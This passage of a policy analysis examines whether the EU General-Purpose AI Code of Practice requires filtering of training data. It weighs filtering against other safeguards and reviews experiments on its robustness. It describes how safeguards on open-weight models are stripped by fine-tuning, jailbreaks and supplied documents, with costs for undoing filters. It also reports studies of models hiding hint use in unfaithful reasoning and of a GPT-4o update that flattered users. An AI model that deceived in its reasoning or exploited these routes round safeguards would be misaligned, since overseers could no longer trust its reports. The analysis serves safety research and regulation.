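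Proportionality also limits the obligation. Under recital (c), which refers to Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act, risk assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risks. A signatory whose model has little knowledge of dangerous biology would not need to filter billions of documents to reduce a risk that is already low. But proportionality can also favour filtering. If a model could help cause mass deaths, the expense of running an extra classifier before training may be small compared with that risk.

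The precautionary principle in recital (g) supports filtering where scientific evidence is too weak to assess a risk fully. A developer that cannot tell how much a model would help an attacker might prefer not to teach it the relevant material. However, the recital explicitly applies the principle only to identifying risks, where signatories should take current trends into account. It does not specify which mitigation to choose under uncertainty.

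Finally, Article 55(1)(b) of the Act obliges providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". This is a duty to lower risk, and the legislator left the method open. The reference to "sources" arguably favours filtering, because a successful filter prevents the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, while a classifier on its answers leaves that knowledge inside the model.

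That argument is weaker than it seems. The chapter's list of potential risk sources includes capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which filtering can reduce, but it also includes release strategies, access to tools, and vulnerability to the removal of safeguards. A provider that limits access to a model or makes its safeguards harder to remove is therefore also addressing sources of risk. *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, says the Code is not meant to add new obligations or extend existing ones. If the Act does not require filtering in general, it would be strange for one of the Code's examples to require it.

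### When leaving out filtering would breach the Code

A signatory that does not filter breaches the Code if all of the following are true:

- It has identified a systemic risk that depends on something the model learns from its training data, such as hazardous knowledge or a tendency to deceive.
- With its other mitigations in place, the risk still fails its acceptance criteria, including the safety margin.
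- Filtering would make the risk acceptable, and no other available measure would.
- It proceeds with the development, release or use of the model anyway.

In such a case the signatory would breach Measure 4.2 by proceeding and Measure 5.1 by failing to implement appropriate mitigations. The third condition would be difficult to prove, because it concerns a filtered model that the signatory never trained. The AI Office would find it easier to argue that the existing mitigations were inadequate as a whole. It would then not need to identify filtering as the missing measure, and the signatory could correct the problem in another way.

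A signatory can also create an obligation for itself. Under Measure 1.2, signatories implement the processes and measures in their Framework. If a company's Framework commits it to filter hazardous biology from the training data of every model above a certain size, it has to do so, even if other mitigations would have been enough. To change this commitment, the company must update the Framework and record how and why in a changelog, and the updated Framework must still be at least state-of-the-art. For some signatories, this may be the most direct way filtering becomes binding, though vague wording such as "We may filter training data where appropriate" would commit them to almost nothing.

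Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, notes that providers need not retrain models already on the market, or make them unlearn material, if this is not feasible. Filtering the pretraining data of such a model would mean retraining it, so a provider of a model released before August 2025 could probably rely on this point if asked why it had not filtered. It would still have to mitigate the risk by other means, since Article 55 applies to these models after the transition period.

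A signatory does not breach the Code merely because its competitors filter and it does not, or because its filter removes less than theirs. It also does not breach the Code if it considered filtering, found that this would remove too much medical knowledge, and made the risk acceptable in another way.

### What follows under the AI Act

A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the AI Act. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, so it would have to show that the provider failed in its duties under Article 55, for instance by releasing a model without adequately mitigating a systemic risk. However, the Commission takes the Code's commitments into account when it sets a fine, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an early 2025 article on the Code's second draft.

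In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories more predictability and less administrative work, and says it will focus its enforcement on monitoring their adherence to the Code. A signatory that departs from its commitments on safety mitigations would lose much of this advantage, because it could no longer cite the Code as evidence that it had complied with Article 55 on that point.

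Under Objective A of the chapter, adherence also "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could follow every measure, conclude from its own tiers that the biological risk is acceptable, and not filter. The AI Office could still find that the tiers were too lenient and that the company had not mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires.

Legal commentators disagree about whether complying with the Code creates a presumption of conformity with the corresponding requirements of the Act. With such a presumption, a company would have to prove its compliance only if someone produced evidence against it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law article, states that the Code has this effect, and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* said the same of the draft. The DLA Piper post states that it does not. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the Commission's guidelines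 also rule out a presumption, although the AI Office may take adherence into account when it monitors a provider.

The text of the Act supports those who deny that following the Code gives a presumption of conformity. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers may rely on codes of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists, but only compliance with a European harmonised standard gives them the presumption. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025 found that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. That opinion approves the Code as a way to show compliance but does not create a presumption. A signatory therefore cannot argue that it complies with the Act because it filters its data and filtering is the Code's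 first example.

### Providers that have not signed

Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, cannot breach Measure 5.1, but Article 55 still obliges them to mitigate systemic risks. Orrick notes that these providers must show compliance by other means. They might follow international standards or their own safety policies. They may also choose to filter, but the Act does not require this of them or of signatories.

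Non-signatories' freedom has some disadvantages. A signatory can describe its mitigations in terms the AI Office already knows, and the Office has agreed to focus on whether the signatory follows the Code. A non-signatory has to explain its method and why it is good enough. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, regulators may look more closely at non-signatories. If a company neither filters nor has signed, the main question would be whether its other mitigations work for the kind of model it releases.

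Non-signatories may still find it useful to compare their measures with the Code. Paul, Weiss advises providers of models with systemic risk to consider the Code's requirements and identify which they should implement as best practice. The Code sets a demanding standard for mitigations in Measures 4.1, 4.2 and 5.1, but it lists filtering only as one example of how to meet that standard.

The Code could in theory bind providers that have not signed it. The AI Act allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" within the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision that applies the law in more detail. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that the Act does not define this term. On a broad reading, general validity could make the Code enforceable against every provider, the way Germany can extend a collective labour agreement to a whole sector. On a narrow reading, it would only make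 the Code usable across the whole EU. Even on the broad reading, a non-signatory such as Meta would be bound by Measure 5.1 as written. It would have to implement appropriate mitigations and could not proceed with unacceptable risks, but filtering would still be only an example of a mitigation, not a requirement.

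## How does filtering compare with the other mitigations the Code lists?

Filtering is the only one of the eight example mitigations in Measure 5.1 that withholds material from the model. Most of the other seven act on a finished model or on the people and systems around it. They are easier to add late and to correct, but several stop working once the provider publishes the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. How much a provider needs filtering therefore depends on when it discovers a risk and how it releases the model.

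### The other seven examples

After filtering, the list in Measure 5.1 continues with these items:

- Monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Software around the model checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. The model may still know the answer, but the user does not see it.
- Changing the model's behaviour. The developer trains the model further so that it refuses certain requests or gives unhelpful responses to them. This usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place.
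- Staging access to the model. The provider opens the model to a small group and widens access as it learns more. The Code's examples include limiting the API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model, to vetted users, and not publishing the weights at first.
- Offering tools for other actors. The Code doesn't name any, but a provider could, for instance, give hospitals software that finds security flaws, or give companies that build on its model a ready-made classifier for dangerous requests.
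- Quantitative safety guarantees. These are techniques that show, with high assurance, that a model's behaviour stays within a numerical limit, such as a maximum probability of a certain kind of harmful action. The Code gives no example.
- Safe ecosystems of AI agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as booking travel or writing and running code. The Code mentions ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.
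- Other emerging mitigations. The Code's two illustrations are making a model's chain of thought more transparent and defending against a model that undermines its own safeguards.

The table compares all eight mitigations, which the chapter does not do. The entries on guarantees and agents are the least certain because the Code barely describes those techniques.

| Example | When it applies | What it acts on | Who controls it after release | Does it still work once the weights are public? |
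|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Before pretraining or fine-tuning | What the model learns | Nobody, because its effect is in the weights | Yes, but users can supply the missing material or train the model on it |
| Input and output filters | During use | Requests and answers | Whoever runs the model | Only if the person running the model keeps them |
| Changing behaviour | Mostly after pretraining | How the model responds | The provider, if it hosts the model | Yes, until someone trains it away |
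| Staged access | At release and afterwards | Who can use the model, and how | The provider | No, publication ends it |
| Tools for other actors | Usually at release and afterwards | Other people's products and defences | Whoever adopts the tools | Yes, where others use them |
| Quantitative guarantees | Probably before release | A defined aspect of behaviour | Depends on the technique | Probably only for an unmodified model |
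| Safe ecosystems of agents | During use | How agents deal with each other and with online services | Agent operators and the services they use | Partly, where services insist on them |
| Other emerging mitigations | Varies | Varies | Usually whoever runs the model | Varies, but monitoring works only if the user runs it |

Filtering's main advantage is durability, but it withholds the same knowledge from every user. A provider with staged access can give a vetted vaccine laboratory answers that it refuses to anonymous users. If it had instead removed the relevant papers before training, it would have to train or fine-tune another version of the model for the laboratory.

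Filters on training data are also hard to correct. If an output classifier blocks too many harmless questions, the provider can replace it without changing the model, but a data filter that removed too much or too little has already affected the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safeguards for models with public weights, points out that a developer may only notice at the end of a long training run that its filter did not work, and may then have to start again.

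### The timing problem

A signatory has to complete the chapter's full cycle of assessment and then mitigation at least before it places the model on the market. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says providers carry out this process around major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one.

This order suits output filters, refusal training and staged access, which a provider can add to a finished model in response to test results, but it does not suit the filtering of pretraining data. By the time the provider can test the model, the model has already learned from the dataset, so filtering the data then means paying for a second training run. The more the provider spent on the first run, the less attractive this becomes.

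The European Commission's interpretation of the model lifecycle widens the gap. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run, which builds the model's general capabilities. Developers choose and clean most of the data before that. Filtering is still better seen as a mitigation, because it takes effect during the run by determining what the model learns. A strict reader could conclude, however, that developers filter before the duty to mitigate risks "along the entire model lifecycle" applies. Even if filtering counts as a mitigation, the duty to assess the model continuously starts too late to help the developer decide what to filter.

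The problem is much smaller at the fine-tuning stage. Datasets are smaller and runs are cheaper, so a developer can test the model, find a bad tendency, remove the examples that seem to cause it and fine-tune again from the same pretrained model. The Code's example, unfaithful chain-of-thought traces, belongs mostly to this stage. Filtering therefore fits the chapter's cycle reasonably well for such traces but badly for hazardous knowledge.

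#### Where the chapter allows for early decisions

The Framework is the best place for an early decision on filtering, because a signatory already sets out its risk tiers and planned mitigations there. A signatory could, for example, define a tier at which a model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, estimate that its next model will reach that tier, and commit to filtering that model's pretraining data. CSET points out that defining the tiers in advance makes it harder for providers to adjust their risk tolerance when a release is near. A filtering commitment made before anyone knows how the new model will perform has the same effect.

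The signatory also has to review the Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. Under Measure 1.3, the review must take into account how the signatory expects to develop its models over the next 12 months. A company planning a large training run in that period would have to consider whether its planned mitigations suit the resulting model, and filtering is easiest to add while the run is still being planned.

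Trigger points, at which signatories run lighter tests, help once training is under way. Signatories can define them by training compute or by stage of development. For example, a developer could save a copy of the model after each tenth of the planned compute and test its knowledge of dangerous biology. If the scores rose faster than expected, the developer could stop training early or filter the data the model had not yet seen. Filtering at that stage would only partly work, because the model would keep what it had already learned. A low score early in the run could also be falsely reassuring.

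Developers can also test filtering before the main training run. The Commission's guidelines mention that smaller experimental runs may precede it, and a developer can use these to train one small model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare their dangerous knowledge and general ability. The chapter does not require such a test. The results also carry over imperfectly, since a small model may be too weak to show the capability that makes the large one dangerous.

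According to the guidelines, a provider may develop some mitigations once and apply them to all its relevant models. A filtering pipeline is a good candidate because the provider can start with the classifier and list of excluded sources it used for one model when it filters data for the next.

#### Where it does not help

The chapter does not require signatories to decide on filtering before pretraining starts. Measure 4.2 covers development as well as release, so a signatory needs some basis for believing that the risks are acceptable before it proceeds. But it can base that belief on the assumption that refusal training and output filters will be enough, and discover only after the pretraining run that they are not.

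The Framework deadline does not close the gap either. The guidelines expect providers to estimate their training compute before the large run starts and, if it will exceed the threshold for systemic risk, to notify the Commission within two weeks. The signatory then has four weeks to confirm its Framework. A company that makes its estimate on 1 March could notify the Commission on 15 March and confirm its first Framework on 12 April, by which time the run might have been going for a month. This mainly affects companies training their first model of this size, because others already have a Framework.

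The notification covers compute, not data. A provider may argue at this stage that its model will not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission advises it to include any information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as "data curation and processing techniques". A filter that removes hazardous biology would rarely support this argument, since a model can be weak in virology and still be among the best at everything else. A provider that accepts that its model is among the most advanced cannot use a filter to avoid the classification, because the Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for exemption. The provider can only count the filter towards its duty to mitigate.

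*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, fills part of this gap by recommending a separate risk analysis before development begins. The developer estimates how dangerous the planned model would be with its safeguards intact and with them removed, and uses the difference to choose the model's size and how much to invest in safety training. The paper cites evidence that this difference grows with model size. The Code has no equivalent step, though a signatory could include one in its Framework.

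### How the release strategy changes which mitigations count

Under Measure 5.1, signatories choose mitigations "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", so the same mitigation can be appropriate for one model and inadequate for another with identical abilities. An output classifier is a serious safeguard when a model runs on the provider's servers, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable when people run the model on their own machines.

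Appendix 1.3.3 lists release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of systemic risk. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to match the skills of the relevant attackers when they test what a model can do. Appendix 3.3 requires them to test safety mitigations more thoroughly the more their acceptance decision depends on those mitigations. A provider that publishes weights and relies on a filter therefore has to try to defeat the filter, including by fine-tuning the model on the kind of material the filter removed.

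Publishing a model's weights also changes which attackers matter. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources close to the developer's own. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download, so a provider cannot assume that a safeguard will stop novices just because novices could not remove it themselves. However, the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware to run and fine-tune, so many people cannot use them directly.

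A provider that hosts its model can also undo a mistake. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. When they wrote, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no comparable way to recall those copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting platforms can remove versions modified for harmful purposes, but this does not delete copies users already have. The Code's option to "withdraw, or recall" a model under Measure 4.2 is therefore of little use once the weights are public. The security duties under Commitment 6 also end at that point, because the weights no longer need protecting from theft.

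The word "strategy" means that providers that publish in stages have to choose mitigations for the whole plan. If a company plans to offer a model through an API for three months and then release the weights, access controls justify the API period but not the release of the weights.

### Two providers with the same finding

Two invented companies illustrate this. Hostco sells access to its model through an API and keeps the weights on its own servers. Openco publishes the weights of its models. Neither has filtered its pretraining data. Three months before their planned launches, both test their new models with the safeguards removed and find that the models help people with a basic biology education plan the production of a dangerous virus much better than a search engine does. Under both companies' Frameworks, this risk is unacceptable unless mitigations reduce it.

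Hostco has several options that don't involve its training data:

- It can train the model to refuse such requests.
- It can run a classifier on inputs and outputs, watch for accounts that repeatedly probe the limits, and close them.
- It can open advanced biology functions only to laboratories whose identity it has checked.
- It can refuse to let customers fine-tune the model on biological data. This matters because, as Tse and colleagues point out, customers can also use fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models.

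Hostco then hires experts to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. If they find any, it improves the classifier and tests again. It may reach an acceptable level of risk, including the safety margin, without filtering its training data. It would still be vulnerable to jailbreaks that the experts missed and to theft of the model's weights, so its case that the risk is acceptable also depends on the security measures under Commitment 6.

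Openco can use the same refusal training and publish the same classifier, but its users can delete the classifier and fine-tune the refusals away. It can ban weapons research in its licence, and Measure 4.2 mentions licences as a way to restrict a release, but a licence will not deter a person planning a biological attack. It can try to remove the material from the model after training, although such methods have so far held up poorly against further training. It can also start by giving access to a few testers, which will give it more information but won't make the published model safer.

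Openco now has three realistic choices. It can sell access through an API and keep the weights private, which puts it in Hostco's position. It can cancel the release. Or it can filter hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, retrain the model and repeat the assessment. Filtering would have been far cheaper a year earlier. Casper and colleagues cite one multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, whereas filtering now would require Openco to pay for another complete training run.

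Even with filtering, Openco may be unable to release the new model. A user can paste a virology paper into the request or connect the model to a search engine, and Casper and colleagues note that a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them if given the relevant text. Hostco's classifier could catch some of these requests, but Openco has no control over them. Openco has to test the filtered model with such documents and with adversarial fine-tuning. If the risk is still unacceptable, the Code would bar publication of this model too, even though Openco had adopted the first example on the list.

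Measure 5.1 calls for mitigations that are robust in the circumstances of each release, and Openco has chosen circumstances in which fewer of them work. Openco could fairly object that this makes the Code harder on it than on Hostco, although their models are equally capable. The test in Measure 5.1 does not include the benefits of open weights, such as independent research, privacy and lower dependence on a few companies.

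### Which examples replace filtering, and which support it

For a hosted model, the main substitutes for filtering hazardous knowledge from training data are input and output filters and staged access, usually together with refusal training. They address the same risk later, by preventing the wrong people from getting that knowledge from the model. Quantitative guarantees could in principle also replace filtering, if a provider could show that the model almost never gives dangerous instructions. For an open-weight model, the guarantee would also have to hold after users modify the model, which is much harder.

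Anthropic used staged access when it released Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model with strong coding skills, in 2026. It restricted the model to selected, vetted partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to a legal commentary published on Mondaq, the company wanted to reduce misuse, particularly for cybercrime, and give defenders time to adapt. The commentary presents this as the kind of mitigation the Code suggests, but it does not show that the Code caused the decision. Anthropic's stated reasons would apply without the Code.

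Filtering would have been a poor alternative for Mythos. The commentary attributes the model's cyber abilities to its broader skill with software, because a model that can understand and change complex programs can also find their weaknesses. Anthropic could have removed known exploits from the training data, but the model might have worked out new ones from its general knowledge of code. Removing enough code to prevent this would have damaged the coding ability its customers pay for. Casper and colleagues also list hacking and defensive security as a case where it is unclear whether filtering can separate the harmful ability from the useful one. Access controls avoid this problem because the provider can give defenders the ability while keeping it from attackers.

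When a provider plans to publish a model's weights, staged access can serve as a check on filtering but cannot replace it. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, so it is partly the company's description of its own conduct. The stages gave Z.AI time to find problems while it could still change its plans. If the partners had found dangerous biological knowledge, Z.AI would have had to remove it or keep the weights private, because the access controls ended with publication.

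Refusal training and related methods complement filtering most directly. Filtering limits what a model learns, while behavioural training can also make it decline to use dangerous information that a user supplies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on pretraining data filtering, reports benefits from combining filtering with safeguards added after training, and suggests that filtering can also help closed models. But users of an open-weight model can undo the behavioural training. Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard against the misuse of supplied information that also resists tampering, and treat this as an unsolved problem.

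Filtering can also benefit hosted models as a second line of defence. If a jailbreak gets past Hostco's classifier, a model with little relevant knowledge can reveal less. If someone steals the weights, the classifier, account checks and access limits no longer apply, but the gaps in the model's knowledge remain. Hostco might therefore reasonably filter the training data for its next model even if its present safeguards pass the acceptance test.

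Tools for other actors and safe ecosystems for agents differ more from filtering because they reduce harm outside the model, such as by helping a hospital repair its software or letting a website recognise an automated visitor. They cannot make up for dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model, but they remain useful when someone restores that knowledge or obtains it elsewhere. Some also need cooperation that the provider cannot enforce.

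Filtering is more closely related to the other mitigations in the case of the Code's own example, unfaithful reasoning. The last item on the list includes techniques for making the chain of thought transparent, which depend on the honesty that the filter is meant to protect. A provider that dropped the filter would have to consider whether it could still rely on those techniques.

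## Does the evidence show that filtering is robust enough for the Code?

Published experiments suggest that filtering can be robust enough for a hosted model if the provider combines it with other safeguards, but not that filtering alone can protect an open-weight model. This conclusion applies to hazardous knowledge, the subject of most of the experiments. There is much less evidence about unwanted propensities, including the unfaithful reasoning in the Code's example, and some of it counts against filtering.

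Measure 5.1 gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of the adversarial pressure that mitigations must withstand. The chapter does not define "sufficiently robust" or specify how many training steps a safeguard must survive. The most natural reading is that the risk must still be acceptable, with the safety margin, after attacks that people could realistically carry out given how the model is released. For filtering, a signatory therefore needs to know how much ability the filter removed, how much effort it takes to restore that ability, and whether an attacker can work around its absence without restoring it.

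### How much dangerous knowledge does filtering remove?

*Deep Ignorance* is probably still the most detailed test with biological knowledge. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from the full dataset and the others from filtered versions. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. In the strict version, the researchers deleted all flagged documents, or 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase with more carefully selected texts. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase, which reduced the share deleted there to 4.96%.

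The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one, but circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, lowered the score further. In another version of the test, where the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss on tests unrelated to biology.

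Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small classifier to score every document for harmful information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The company describes the model as medium-sized but does not give its number of parameters or the share of data removed. Even without filtering, the model scored so close to guessing that it had little dangerous knowledge to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the same filter would do to a much more capable model.

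Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier does not guarantee an effective filter. Their most accurate classifier, which used a larger model, scored 0.96 on F1, a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. Adding it as a second check on documents that the small classifier flagged slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used to test the classifiers. A signatory that reports only its classifier's accuracy has therefore not shown that filtering reduced its model's weapons knowledge.

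Later experiments used harmless subjects in place of weapons knowledge, because the models were too small to have dangerous abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. They tested token filtering because models can learn from fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some French from short phrases scattered through English pages. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. Both filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and token filtering also slightly reduced knowledge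 of biology.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The Code does not cover these models because they are not general-purpose, but developers of biological models often rely on filtering. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. In the largest model, predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins became clearly worse (the correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.124), while predictions for other proteins hardly changed. The broadest filter removed 4.8% of the sequences. At 650 million parameters, a filter limited to viruses that infect humans removed only 0.11% of the sequences but had almost two thirds of the broadest filter's effect on the prediction of viral sequences.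 This supports the preference in recital (f) for targeted methods.

### How much fine-tuning does it take to undo a filter?

The main attack in *Deep Ignorance* trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of sensitive biology text, over about 10,000 parameter updates. Throughout, the models still lacked much of the filtered knowledge. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred updates, so filtering withstood more than ten times as many. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. This matters for open-weight models because many people fine-tune them for legitimate purposes and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

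Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours of training on a single high-end chip and costs roughly 50 dollars. They say this is enough to recover the lost performance, whereas the original paper presents it as the amount of training that the models resisted. On either reading, nobody has shown that the filter survives an attack costing thousands of dollars.

For an attacker, data may be a bigger obstacle than compute. *Deep Ignorance* cites a cost of more than 200,000 dollars for creating the WMDP datasets and tests, and predicts that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But it also notes that the link between the quality of an attacker's dataset and the success of the attack is poorly understood, so an attacker might get far with ordinary published papers.

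Restoring the filtered ability was cheap in protein models of every size. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences for 47 to 79 dollars of compute. The sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to write them. Training the filtered model on permitted data, in this case laboratory results for non-viral proteins, also closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model on a related subject might therefore restore part of the ability unintentionally.

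*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the lowest figure for how much data it takes to undo filtering in a language model. The paper removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of all tokens, from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. This is far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two papers measured different things. *DETER* measured how well the model predicts the next word in medical papers, which probably improves quickly once a model has seen their style and vocabulary, while *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of facts. The models also differed in size and training, so neither figure shows how much data it generally takes to undo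 a filter.

They then tried to make recovery harder by training the model against some of the removed documents, with one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, and the model lost little general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the pretraining data, and every method they tested failed within the attacks they ran. The technique also goes beyond filtering, because the model sees some of the dangerous material.

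How filtering compares with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, also depends on the kind of filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to undo their strongest token filter as to undo unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. A provider that removes whole documents therefore cannot assume that the best results for token filtering apply to its model.

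| Experiment | Largest model | Share removed | Loss in the filtered subject | Loss elsewhere | Fine-tuning needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion parameters | 8.42% of pretraining documents | Down to chance on one version of the biology test | None clear outside biology | Much of the effect lasted through 305 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | Not published | Not published | From 33.7% to 30.8%, with chance at 25% | None significant | Not tested |
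| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 3% to 50% of tokens in a test at 521 million parameters | Around chance on two medical exams | Slight, in biology | 1.5 to 13 times as much as unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Up to 4.8% of protein sequences | Correlation lower by 0.124 on viral mutations | Almost none | 47 to 79 dollars of compute |
| Glarou and Jaggi | About 1 billion | 20% of tokens | Worse on medical questions | Some, in biology | 100,000 tokens |

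### Jailbreaks, pasted documents and search tools

Filtering should do well against jailbreaks, because a prompt cannot bring out knowledge that a model never acquired. The results in *Deep Ignorance* mostly support this. The researchers put 16 solved examples before each question and, in a separate test, ran an automated search for text that pushes the model towards the right answer. Filtered models held up better than circuit-broken ones against the automated search but worse against the solved examples. Combining filtering with circuit-breaking gave more protection against both the solved examples and attacks on the model's internal processing.

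Filtering is weak against information that the user supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about sensitive biology that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no safeguard or combination of safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied document together.

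One partial defence of filtering is that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for facts on a single page, but weaker when the model can explain a paper, combine it with others and help when an experiment fails. The provider of a hosted model can make use of these abilities by connecting the model to a database of sensitive papers only for vetted users.

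### Do the results apply to larger models?

None of the models whose sizes are published comes close to those the chapter covers. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than 1/400 of the AI Act's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities, and it is also below the Commission's figure for counting a model as general-purpose.

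The gap between filtered and unfiltered models does grow with model size. Rathi and Radford found this, as did Maiwald and colleagues, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that filtering scales favourably in language models. Larger models learn more from data on the filtered subject, so removing that data makes a bigger difference to them.

The evidence on resistance to fine-tuning is less reassuring because it shows no consistent trend with model size. In the protein models, the cost of recovery rose from almost nothing at 35 million parameters to 47 to 79 dollars at 3 billion. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo plain filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000, as the models grew about ninefold. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining. It is therefore unsafe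 to extrapolate from any of these results to a model hundreds of times larger.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added errors. Removing more data can compensate for a poor classifier, but it somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Accurate labels may also be harder to get for the largest models, because the labels in these experiments came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. Casper and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter correctly classed as harmless.

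### Why might unfaithful reasoning traces teach unfaithful reasoning?

Developers often teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on worked solutions, many of them written by other models. This training makes each word of a solution more likely given the words before it, but does not check whether the written steps led to the answer. Suppose a solution takes its answer from a hint in the question and justifies it with faulty algebra. The hint predicts the last line better than the algebra does. A model trained on thousands of such solutions can learn to take its answer from a hint and to write a calculation that leaves the hint out.

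Such samples can easily get into a dataset, since the simplest way to choose worked solutions is to keep those with the correct final answer. A solution that reached the answer through a hint or a memorised test question passes this check. Unfaithfulness is also hard to see in the text, because a neat and correct derivation may have had no influence on the answer. The usual test is to change the question, for instance by removing the hint, and see whether the answer changes. This requires running the model that produced the trace, so a developer can't test traces it collected from the web this way.

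Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used this kind of test. The researchers inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Rates may differ in newer models, but these results show that unfaithful traces were common in the output of leading models in early 2025, and other developers may use this output as training data.

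Filtering cannot address every cause of the problem. Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct answers, so there are no traces to filter in advance. The developer could discard suspect traces during training, but this would make the filter part of the reward process. If the model learned to produce traces that pass the filter, its reasoning could look more faithful without being so.

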